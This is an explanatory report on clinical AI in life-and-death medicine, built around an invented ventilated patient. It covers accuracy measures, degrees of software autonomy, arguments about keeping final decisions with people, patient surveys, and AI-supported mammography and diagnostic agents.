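# Human Decisions in Life-and-Death Medicine: AI in Diagnosis, End-of-Life Care and the Allocation of Scarce Treatment

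## The parts of a medical decision and where AI enters

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patients' records, scans and monitor readings to help diagnose illness, predict its course or carry out parts of care. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, divide it into two broad kinds. Predictive AI estimates the risk of a future event, such as a sudden deterioration, so that staff can turn first to the patients most at risk. Generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, extracts, summarises and writes text. Hospitals can link it to other software to carry out tasks with several steps.

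Much of the writing on AI in life-and-death medicine concerns emergency and intensive care. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers and counted the uses each discussed. Risk prediction appeared in 25 papers, diagnosis in 20, and triage in 15. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care or, in a disaster, by who should receive it. Only two papers discussed software that proposes a solution, and one discussed software that prescribes. Because the review covers papers about ethics and law, its counts are a poor guide to what hospitals have installed. They do suggest that AI enters a medical decision mostly by supplying facts and forecasts, which are only part of the decision.

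### One patient, four parts

Mrs Dekker, an invented patient, is 70 and mildly frail. She is in intensive care with severe pneumonia and has spent twelve days sedated on a mechanical ventilator, getting neither better nor worse. The ventilator is a life-sustaining treatment, meaning that her doctors expect her to die without it. They can continue it, continue it for a week and then reassess (a "time-limited trial"), or withdraw it. Withdrawing a treatment means stopping it after it has begun, while withholding it means never starting it, as when doctors agree not to begin dialysis if her kidneys fail. Under any of these plans she can have palliative care, which relieves suffering in serious illness with or without treatment aimed at cure.

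Her doctors begin by establishing the facts, such as whether the infection is responding to the antibiotic and whether the shadows on her chest scan show fluid that will clear or scarring that will not. Later evidence can confirm or refute their answers, and software that reads scans can help with such questions.

The next part is the prognosis, a forecast of how Mrs Dekker's illness will develop under each option. A mortality score shows only how often patients with similar readings died under whatever care they received. APACHE II, a widely used severity score, estimates risk across a population, and hospitals use it mainly to compare their results, according to *How prognostic information influences care planning in adult intensive care units*. Someone also has to choose which outcome to forecast. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care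 medicine* lists survival, quality of life and the ability to manage everyday activities, and a model trained only to predict death cannot forecast the other two for Mrs Dekker's family.

Suppose everyone at the bedside accepts that Mrs Dekker has a 40% chance of leaving hospital alive, probably short of breath and in need of help at home. They could still disagree about whether several more weeks on a ventilator are worth it, because that is a value judgement. The usual rule is that clinicians do what a competent patient wants unless there is a medical reason against it, as the bioethicist Rebecca Weintraub Brendel puts it in Harvard Medical School's *Should AI Be Used in End-Of-Life Medical Decisions?* Mrs Dekker cannot speak, so her daughter acts as her surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who lacks the capacity to do so.

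Doctors sometimes do this weighing when they call a treatment "futile", a disputed judgement that it offers too little benefit to be worth giving. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish how likely a treatment is to help, which better prediction can estimate more accurately, from how low a chance is too low, which no amount of data can settle. They call cut-offs such as 1% or 0.1% arbitrary, since a patient whose only alternative is certain death may reasonably want a very small chance.

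Other people's interests can also affect the decision. If another patient needs Mrs Dekker's bed, the hospital may have to ration care, which means limiting a treatment that could help someone because money, staff or equipment is short. Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell patients that treatment is futile when the real reason for withholding it is cost. The difference matters to Mrs Dekker's daughter because she would contest a poor prognosis by getting a second medical opinion, but a rationing decision by asking whether the hospital applies its rule fairly.

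Finally, someone has to authorise a course of care. This final decision commits the patient to that course, and someone must answer for it. It is separate from the other parts because who may make it can vary by jurisdiction even when the facts, forecast and values are the same. In Texas, a doctor who has consulted an ethics committee may withdraw treatment judged futile. In Canada, according to Prince and colleagues, doctors may not do so unilaterally, and authority rests with the substitute decision-maker or an independent board.

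A Dutch tool built for exactly Mrs Dekker's situation closely combines prediction and valuation. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, asked 36 intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to choose between continuing life support, a one-week trial and withdrawal for each of 25 hypothetical patients. They then fitted a statistical model to the choices. A doctor enters a patient's details on twelve criteria, and the tool displays the model's estimate of the percentage of colleagues who would choose each course. Eleven criteria describe the patient's condition and prospects, and the twelfth records whether the patient or family would find the expected disability "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable".

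The published weights make it possible to work out Mrs Dekker's case. Say that she had more than five years to live before the pneumonia, that her suffering is limited, and that her doctors expect her to leave with a slight heart limitation, moderate lung impairment and some neurological disability, but without dialysis or tube feeding. If her daughter thinks that she might accept this, the weights imply that about 56% of the doctors would continue, 35% would try another week and 9% would withdraw. Change only the daughter's answer, and the shares become roughly 13%, 32% and 55%. (These percentages are arithmetic on the weights, not results that Thoral and colleagues report.)

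Mrs Dekker's medical condition is the same in both calculations. The doctor enters her expected impairments, so the tool does not supply her prognosis. It forecasts how Amsterdam intensivists would weigh such a case, which is a value judgement, and a forecast of what most doctors would do is not itself a reason to do it. Thoral and colleagues recognise the risk that the system will reinforce majority opinion, and they consider showing percentages instead of advice a partial safeguard. They also note that existing intensive-care datasets lack the factors doctors use for this decision, so a model trained on old records could not simply learn how doctors weigh them.

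### What an accuracy figure measures

Claims about medical AI usually include a number, and the common measures describe different aspects of performance. For example, suppose a hypothetical model flags intensive-care patients as likely to die within 30 days, and we can compare its flags with what happened to 1,000 patients.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
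| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who died whom the model had flagged, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of survivors it did not flag, which is 810 of 900, or 90%. Mrs Dekker's daughter, told that the model has flagged her mother, needs the positive predictive value instead. This is the share of flagged patients who die, which is 80 of 170, or 47%.

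The positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 die, the same sensitivity and specificity yield 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, and the value drops to 14%. A value measured at one hospital may therefore not hold at another.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted 30% risk of death die. A model can rank patients perfectly even if its estimates are all twice the true risk. That error may do little harm in deciding whom a nurse should see first, since only the order matters, but it is serious when people are discussing whether a 40% chance is worth another month of treatment.

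Someone also has to choose the level of risk at which the software flags a patient. A lower threshold identifies more of the patients who will die, but it also flags more of those who will live. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the flag leads to. An unnecessary visit from the palliative care team does little harm, but stopping the ventilator of a patient who would have recovered kills her. Software that appears only to predict may therefore already contain a value judgement.

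Hospitals can check these measures locally by running a model with its outputs hidden from staff and comparing those outputs with what happens to patients. The measures become harder to interpret once staff act on the outputs. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that if alerts lead to treatment that prevents deaths, the link between prediction and outcome weakens, and a useful model can appear to be getting worse.

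### Four degrees of involvement

The number of degrees is a convention. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has six, while the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to describing AI in the codes for American medical services, has three categories, the last with three levels. The panel that maintains the codes accepted a revision in May 2026. Four degrees are enough for decisions like Mrs Dekker's, and a practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the clinician does nothing.

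Software that only informs neither proposes nor takes a course of action. The association's article *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* includes measurements from electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound among its examples. A risk score for Mrs Dekker would also belong in this category.

When the software recommends a course of action, the clinician still decides whether to accept it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared recommending with only informing. They gave 35 clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians had no AI support in some cases, a running summary of the patient's information in others, and the summary followed by a recommendation in the rest. They decided correctly more often with the recommendation than with no support,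 even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their accuracy. The study does not establish that recommending is better than informing, because results with the two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other, and the researchers simulated the AI and so controlled how often it erred.

Both informing and recommending count as decision support, since a clinician still makes the final decision. In this report, an autonomous system is software that completes a clinical task without a person approving each case. The American Medical Association uses "autonomous" more broadly. It includes even its Level I software, which recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must then implement or reject.

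Some software reverses the usual default by acting unless a clinician stops it. The association's Level II covers software that gives a physician a reasonable opportunity to cancel before it acts, and Level III covers software that starts on its own and continues until a physician intervenes. Some intensive-care units already have such machines. INTELLiVENT-ASV is a ventilator mode that continuously adjusts oxygen, pressure and breathing rate in response to the patient's readings. Sinnige, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, compared it with conventional ventilation under a strict protocol in 1,201 patients. Over the first 28 days, patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with the automated mode and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference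 that chance could easily explain. Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond equipoise*, object that the trial never measured staff workload, which the technology was meant to reduce.

The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary of the trial, reports that clinicians could override the machine's preset targets at any time and still made the decision to remove the breathing tube. Such a ventilator would adjust Mrs Dekker's oxygen without anyone's approval, but its software would play no part in deciding whether she should stay on a ventilator at all.

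At the far end, software completes the task alone, with no clinician watching the case in order to step in. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a Utah programme that allows AI models to refill prescriptions, which normally repeats a prescriber's earlier choice. Their own example of fully automated prediction is a predefined, low-risk action, and they still expect the system to pass some cases to staff.

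### Where the human stands

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that a single label for a system's autonomy can hide who sets its goals, who approves risky actions, who can override it and who answers for the result. The phrase "a human in the loop" has the same weakness. *Clinical AI in Radiology* uses it both for radiologists who label images during a model's development and for those who check the model's output before it enters a patient's record. Poursoltan and colleagues reserve it for staff who review an output and decide whether to use it, and describe people who check after the software has acted as "on the loop".

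In Mrs Dekker's hospital, the human could hold any of four positions. In the first, a committee might choose the rule, such as the risk level at which the model flags a patient, or an allocation rule, which ranks patients in advance for a scarce resource. The committee's members have real control, but they have never met her. In the second, her own doctor might approve each case. This is human review in the strict sense, meaning that a person examines an AI output before it takes effect and can reject it, though the definition doesn't specify how often the review catches errors.

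Or a doctor might handle only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. Some models can return "I don't know" when a patient is too unlike those in their training data. But if the software is wrong about Mrs Dekker and doesn't flag her case, no doctor will see it.

The last position is to hear appeals. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* holds that patients should be able to ask for human reconsideration, learn the reasons for the resulting decision and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm, and that institutions should specify who reviews, when, with what information and with what power to reverse. Timing is critical for Mrs Dekker because her daughter's appeal can help only if someone hears it before the ventilator stops, whereas a hospital that wrongly refuses a scan can still order it the following week.

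## Reasons for keeping the final decision with a person

Leaving the final decision to a person takes staff time and can delay care. If the software decides better than the staff do, it also leads to avoidable deaths. Anyone who wants a doctor rather than software to decide whether to stop a patient's ventilator therefore has to say what patients gain in return. Some of the usual reasons rest on the software's mistakes, and they become weaker as the software improves. Others would apply even if the software's forecasts were never wrong.

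### The case for the more accurate system

The argument against human control is short:

1. A medical decision should do the patient as much good as possible.
2. For some decisions, software makes fewer harmful mistakes than doctors do.
3. A doctor who can overrule the software will sometimes do so when it is right, and she will cause more harm this way than she prevents.
4. Therefore, for those decisions, she should not have the final say.

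Evidence for the second premise is growing. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment, although one of the comparisons used simulated examinations. Even some defenders of human control accept the point about diagnosis. In an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard grant that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

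A doctor's review of software's decisions can prevent deaths or add to them. Suppose that doctors deciding alone make 300 fatal mistakes in 100,000 decisions and that software alone makes 200. Refusing to use the software then leads to 100 more deaths. Now suppose that a doctor reviews every output and catches 50 of the software's 200 mistakes. If she also causes 80 deaths by overruling it when it was right, the total is 230, which is 30 more than with the software alone. If she causes only 20 such deaths, the total is 170, which is 30 fewer. The third premise is therefore a factual claim, which may be true of one hospital or task and false of another.

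Doctors are also inconsistent. The Amsterdam weights imply that doctors would reach three different decisions about Mrs Dekker, so what happens to her depends partly on who is on duty. Unlike software, doctors get tired. They also have prejudices they may not notice, though a model trained on biased records can repeat the bias.

In the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, the Harvard bioethicist Brendel says that AI could help care for people who live more than a day's travel from a doctor. For these patients, software only has to be better than no care. A rule that a doctor must approve every case could leave them without care.

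The argument depends on people agreeing about what counts as a mistake. In the ventilator trial described earlier, researchers counted days alive and off the machine, and nearly everyone wants more of those. But a count like that cannot settle whether Mrs Dekker should spend another month on a ventilator for a chance of going home disabled. A defender of the software can reply that many life-and-death decisions are not like hers. When the only question is which antibiotic will clear an infection, patients agree about the goal, and a doctor who insists on deciding needs a reason other than a conflict of values.

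### Arguments that weaken as software improves

One such justification is the danger of a single error repeated across many patients:

1. When many hospitals use the same system, it makes the same mistake with every patient of a certain kind.
2. Nobody can reverse the mistake for a patient who has died of it.
3. Doctors make more varied mistakes, so some of them will treat such patients correctly and reveal the error.
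4. Therefore a person should decide each irreversible case.

A model might badly underestimate the survival chances of patients with a rare lung infection. Two hundred hospitals might each treat five of these patients a year, all of whom would recover with longer treatment. If every hospital followed the model and withdrew the ventilator, 1,000 people would die in a year, and there would be no survivors to show that the forecast was wrong. Individual doctors might be just as pessimistic on average, but a few would continue treatment, and their patients' recoveries would give the others a reason to reconsider.

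Shared errors are worse than independent ones because they can take longer to discover and because all the harm falls on one kind of patient. At the same error rate, both cause the same number of deaths on average.

Doctors share errors too, since they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, and changing the habits of thousands of them takes years. A developer can correct a model everywhere with one update, but only after somebody notices the problem. Hospitals can make problems easier to notice without asking a doctor to approve every case, for example by introducing the system in a few places first or by continuing treatment for some patients it predicts will die. Requiring a doctor's approval won't help if the doctors all accept what the software recommends. So the argument supports human supervision of the system more strongly than a human decision for each patient, and it weakens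 as rare errors become rarer.

Another reason is that trials and guidelines skew towards the populations studied, as Parsons and Rodman point out. Real patients often differ from those populations because they have several illnesses at once, live in difficult circumstances or want something other than what the trial measured. Better data could reduce much of the difficulty caused by unusual combinations of illness, but data about other people's illnesses can't establish whether a particular patient would give up two months of life to spend the rest at home.

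### Arguments that would survive perfect accuracy

Suppose, then, that the software's forecasts are perfect. The conflict of values remains:

1. Mrs Dekker's options differ in how long she may live, how much she will suffer and how disabled she may be.
2. Well-informed people who agree on all of these facts can still weigh them differently, and no later event will show which of them was right.
3. An accuracy figure therefore cannot establish that software has made the correct choice.
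4. The weighing belongs to the person who must live with the result or, if she cannot do it, to someone entitled to speak for her.

Brendel gives the example of a forecast that a patient has less than a 5% chance of survival. She says doctors might view that chance differently after a violent assault than when someone with a long illness has said that she has had a wonderful life and doesn't want to go through it again.

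This argument supports letting the patient decide, which is different from letting the doctor decide. It is just as wrong for a doctor to impose her own view of a life worth living as it is to use software that applies an average one. People who defend "human judgement" often go from saying that the patient should decide to saying that the doctor should, without giving a reason.

In *Algorithmic care*, Batôt and Belli (2025) give a reason to doubt that a patient's values can simply be put into the software, as one of the Amsterdam tool's criteria already tries to do. They draw on the philosopher Peter Singer, who might seem likely to support using the more accurate machine because he judges actions by their consequences. But as they read him, a preference is what someone chooses after careful and informed reflection. A statistical substitute for that choice leaves out the reflection that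 gives a preference its moral authority.

In Brendel's experience, people say they would never want to live in a certain condition and then decide otherwise when they reach it. She notes that a year after some devastating injuries, patients report a better quality of life than before. An answer typed into a form may therefore be a poor guide until someone has explained what the choice involves and given the patient time to think.

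The reply works best for patients who can still talk. When a patient can no longer reflect, Singer's approach depends on the balance of pleasure and suffering she can expect, which software might estimate quite well. Because Mrs Dekker is sedated, this argument protects her less than it would if she were awake.

### Who answers for the decision

Parsons and Rodman rest their case on accountability. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

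1. Treating a patient means taking a risk on her behalf, and good treatment sometimes departs from the guidelines.
2. Someone must answer for that choice.
3. Only someone who reasoned about the choice and has a stake in its outcome can truly answer for it.
4. Software has no stake in anything.
5. Therefore a clinician must make the decision, however accurate the software becomes.

Some writers describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They argue, partly on psychological grounds, that a doctor who knows she must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again will weigh the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

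A doctor's personal stake in the outcome may influence her decision, but not always to the patient's benefit. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be harmless after an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary and harmful procedure. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she faces legal liability if the tool proves right. Her stake gives her a reason to do what is safest for herself. If having a stake does make doctors decide better, their results should show it, so this argument for keeping the final decision with a person fails once software without a stake gets better results.

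The moral argument does not depend on results. If Mrs Dekker dies after a wrong decision, her daughter is entitled to an explanation from somebody. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and nobody seems responsible. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. People are usually responsible only for what they could control and could reasonably have known about. Matthias argued that some machines change their own rules while operating, so neither the developer nor the user has enough knowledge or control to be responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. The machine can't be held responsible instead, because it cannot feel shame or suffer punishment.

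Whether medicine has such a gap depends on what responsibility means. Giubilini separates deserving blame from owing an answer, using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he should apologise to the family and explain what happened. According to Maximilian Kiener, he owes them this because he both caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it also causes harm, but owes no such answer because they had no duty to check for one.

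Doctors have a duty to protect their patients. If a doctor relies on software that misses a cancer, she may deserve no blame, but by Kiener's test she still owes the patient an explanation. She might say that she used the tool because it was more reliable than her own eye. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, among others, takes this to mean that there is no responsibility gap.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) disagree in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. As Giubilini reports their argument, a doctor who says that she followed accepted practice assumes what she needs to show, which is that relying on software nobody can explain is good enough practice. They think the responsibility gap is real and want those involved to close it by accepting responsibility together. Their proposal develops one by John Danaher, who wants people to face tragic choices openly and accept that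 the decision is theirs.

If people can take on responsibility in this way, so can a hospital. It can disclose the error, pay compensation and switch the system off everywhere, which no single doctor can do. Imamu Tomlinson, an emergency physician who runs the American healthcare company Vituity, says in Tom's Guide's *AI could transform healthcare for the better* that doctors, healthcare organisations and technology companies must share accountability. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, an article on AI in the treatment of digestive diseases, likewise places ultimate responsibility with professionals and the institutions that use the software. This is the best objection to Parsons and Rodman, because one can agree that someone must answer for a decision and still hold that it need not be the person who made it at the bedside.

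If software decides to stop a patient's treatment, the hospital may be unable to explain the decision to her daughter. It can say that the software is right more often than its doctors, but that describes results across 100,000 patients and doesn't explain why her mother's treatment was stopped. This objection to using software has some force, though it assumes that doctors can explain their own decisions. Giubilini notes that they often cannot, since much routine medicine is opaque even to the people who practise it. A radiologist, for example, may not be able to say exactly why a shadow looks wrong to her. The doctor's advantage is clearest when the decision depended on something she could discuss with the family, such as how much disability the patient would have accepted.

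The accountability argument is also a reason not to let doctors approve AI outputs without thinking, even though a named person is then responsible. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on a clinician to approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the usual position that the treating clinician answers for the patient unless the technology had a fault she could not have foreseen or discovered. But by Parsons and Rodman's condition, a doctor who signs without thinking does not own the decision, so Mrs Dekker's daughter could name the doctor in a complaint and still find nobody able to explain why her mother died.

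### The claim to be heard

An explanation after a death comes too late to change anything. Mrs Dekker's daughter may want to speak before the decision takes effect:

1. A person facing an irreversible decision has a claim to present her case, or have someone present it for her, to whoever can change the outcome.
2. Whoever hears the case must be able to respond to reasons that nobody foresaw, and must have an obligation to take them seriously.
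3. Software has no obligations.
4. Therefore the power to change the outcome must rest with a person.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* similarly argues that trusting a doctor means placing something valuable in her care while one is vulnerable, and that a patient cannot do this with technology that has neither free will nor obligations. Trust may also affect the quality of the decision. According to *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, what patients disclose about a traumatic past depends partly on whether they think the listener has a stake in what happens to them.

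Yet many patients already feel unheard by people. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* acknowledges that some may find a chatbot more empathic than a clinician, though it treats this as a danger. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a virtual nurse explained to patients how to care for themselves after leaving hospital. More than a third preferred the virtual nurse for this task, and only 26% preferred a human. Patients said it gave them time and attention that busy staff had not.

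However, the virtual nurse was explaining a plan and had no power over whether the patient went home. Mrs Dekker's daughter is contesting a decision, so besides patience she needs a listener who is obliged to reconsider it and can keep the ventilator running in the meantime.

Even so, the argument doesn't require a person to make every initial decision. Software could decide, provided that the patient can appeal to a person before it acts. For withdrawing a ventilator, this differs little from having a person decide, because the family must have the chance to appeal in every case. The difference is much larger for a machine that adjusts oxygen from minute to minute. Nobody could hear an appeal about each adjustment, and few patients would want to make one.

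### Proposed limits

*An Expanded Framework* proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. It argues that tests of medical knowledge establish only competence, while patients also rely on institutions that can discipline a doctor and on a relationship with someone who shares responsibility for what happens. It adds that medical schools already recognise the limits of examinations, since a student with perfect marks must still train for years under supervision before practising alone.

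The comparison with students can support the opposite conclusion, because software could go through supervised practice too, with doctors checking its decisions for years before anyone relaxed the supervision. The framework's answer is that doctors gain a kind of moral knowledge by living with the consequences of their choices. Researchers should be able to measure any improvement in care that this knowledge brings, and if it brings none, it is hard to see why a patient should accept a higher risk of death for the sake of it.

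Tomlinson says AI should not decide on its own whether someone receives a life-altering treatment or whether doctors withdraw care. Asked whether humans should always make such decisions, Brendel calls "always" a really strong word, but she finds it hard to imagine wanting to give up human involvement when the consequences are so great.

In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors, and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* lists five lasting responsibilities, including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgement. As Advisory Board (2026) quotes it, the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", which leaves room for software to take over work in which a doctor adds little.

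Most of these limits come from doctors, who have an interest in the answer. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to ask how much harm each limit would do. A limit that holds "however capable AI becomes" would hold whether human control caused 30 extra deaths per 100,000 decisions or 3,000. Such a rule is easiest to defend for choices like Mrs Dekker's, where people disagree about which outcome is worse and nobody can simply count the mistakes. It would be very hard to justify to the families of the 3,000 if the decisions were about which antibiotic to give.

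### What patients, families and doctors say they want

Patients' own wishes could be another reason to keep humans in control. The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. One question was who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were about equally accurate.

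| Preferred arrangement | Share of 12,652 answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| AI and physicians together, physicians decide | 72.9% |
| AI and physicians together, equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and physicians together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

About 79% of the patients surveyed wanted a physician to have the final say, and only 7% wanted AI to have it. But 43% agreed that they would trust a "highly accurate" AI to make a vital decision for them, while 30% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Half of those in very good health would trust such a system, compared with 26% of those in very poor health, who are more likely to face a vital decision soon.

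The sample was not random. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, about half of them in radiology departments, and the authors warn that this may have biased the results. The question about who decides concerned diagnosis, so the answers may not apply to withdrawing life support.

*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* suggests that people have reasons to prefer doctors beyond expecting them to make fewer mistakes. Respondents were divided on whether AI would make fewer errors than doctors, with 36% agreeing, 29% disagreeing and 35% undecided. Yet 71% thought that the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and only 9% disagreed. Respondents also agreed, by 93% to 3%, that being treated as a person is important.

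Rojahn and colleagues surveyed 203 Americans in March 2021 and found that they strongly preferred a human professional to a computer for deciding whom an emergency room should treat first and when a patient should leave hospital. Yet respondents thought humans were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions. In an earlier experiment that Rojahn and colleagues describe, telling people that an AI had outperformed a human doctor hardly changed their trust in the AI.

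Psychologists have found the same reluctance outside medicine. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which people cared more about whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI than about which choice it made.

*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies of who should provide care, in which most patients preferred physicians who use AI as support. In one study, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over screening by a physician alone or AI alone. But in several studies, some patients were willing to rely on AI alone, particularly if it diagnosed more accurately.

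Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons, though from very small groups. For *Qualitative study on ethics in paediatric Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS) research*, Aleksandrova-Yankulovska, Thiemicke and colleagues (2025) held 14 interviews in Istanbul with parents of children with an inflammatory disease. Almost all the parents wanted physicians to decide. They valued talking face to face, and one said that you can see from people's eyes what they mean. Another expected a future AI to do much better than 100 doctors consulting about one patient. The children were stable and the researchers excluded bereaved parents, so none of those interviewed was speaking after the kind of loss that Mrs Dekker's daughter may face.

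Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. All seven rejected AI as the clinical decision-maker, although they disagreed about whether it was capable of triage. Some reasoned that they should remain responsible because the law holds them accountable. That is a good reason for a doctor to be careful under the present law, but it doesn't justify keeping the law as it is.

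A competent adult may refuse a treatment that would probably save her, so she may surely also ask for a human decision and accept the extra risk to herself. Her wish is a good reason for a hospital to offer her one, but it is not evidence that the human will decide better, and it gives her no right to impose the risk on someone else. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, a fifth of patients would have given AI at least equal authority, and the majority's preference for doctors does not show that this minority should accept more dangerous care. The same problem arises when patients compete for a bed, because one patient may die if another chooses a slower or less accurate decision-maker.

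In their main question, Busch and colleagues asked patients to assume that AI and doctors were about equally accurate, so patients could choose the doctor without giving up accuracy. Their answers don't show how many would still choose the doctor if doing so led to 30 additional deaths per 100,000 decisions. That number might change again if the decision were whether to stop a ventilator.

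## Diagnosis: what AI can establish and what remains to be decided

Claims about AI are easier to check in diagnosis than in most of medicine, because a biopsy, an operation or the course of the illness can often show whether the diagnosis was right. Some diagnostic systems are image classifiers, which estimate how likely an existing image is to show a particular disease. Others are built on language models and start with a patient's complaint, so they also have to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Even when either kind of system identifies the illness correctly, the patient may still face a hard choice about treatment.

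### From a mammogram to a biopsy

In Swedish breast screening, staff take two X-ray images of each breast, and two radiologists usually read them independently. Some hospitals have added Transpara, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples). Its developers trained one version on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

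*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program marks suspicious regions in each image and calculates a raw score from 0 to 98. The program then converts the highest raw score into a risk score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. Roughly a tenth of examinations receive each risk score, so a 10 means that a mammogram is among the most suspicious tenth, not that the woman probably has cancer. Screening finds cancer in about 6 women in 1,000, so even if all six scored 10, about 94 of every 100 women with that score would have no cancer found by screening.

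The classifier scores how suspicious each examination is, and the hospital has to decide what each score leads to. At Linköping University Hospital, two radiologists read the examinations that score 8 to 10 and one radiologist reads the rest. Radiologists then choose which women to recall for more X-rays, ultrasound and a biopsy. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* describes a programme in which the diagnosis always came from laboratory examination of tissue.

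The largest test of this arrangement is the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious regions for them, so at least one radiologist read every examination.

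The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%. They did, but they did not establish a reduction, because the results are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

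*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports these results alongside the trial's earlier ones. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. None of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

Part of the rise in sensitivity may reflect overdiagnosis. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. With AI support, screening found 6.4 of about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 of about 6.8 without it. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening. The other third comes from having 0.2 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could explain. Because the researchers assigned the women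 at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap between 8.0 and 6.8. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have come to light more than two years later or never. A biopsy can be correct both for a woman whose life early treatment might save and for one who has an operation she did not need.

### How a language-model system works up a patient

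MIRA, short for Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action, has a much broader task. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt more than 500 real cases as a simulated emergency department. MIRA first questions a virtual patient, a second AI system whose answers match the history in the real patient's notes. It can then order blood tests, scans and cultures, interpret the results and order more. Finally, it commits to a diagnosis and prepares a plan, which may include drugs, a procedure or admission to hospital. Its eleven tools allow over 85,000 possible actions.

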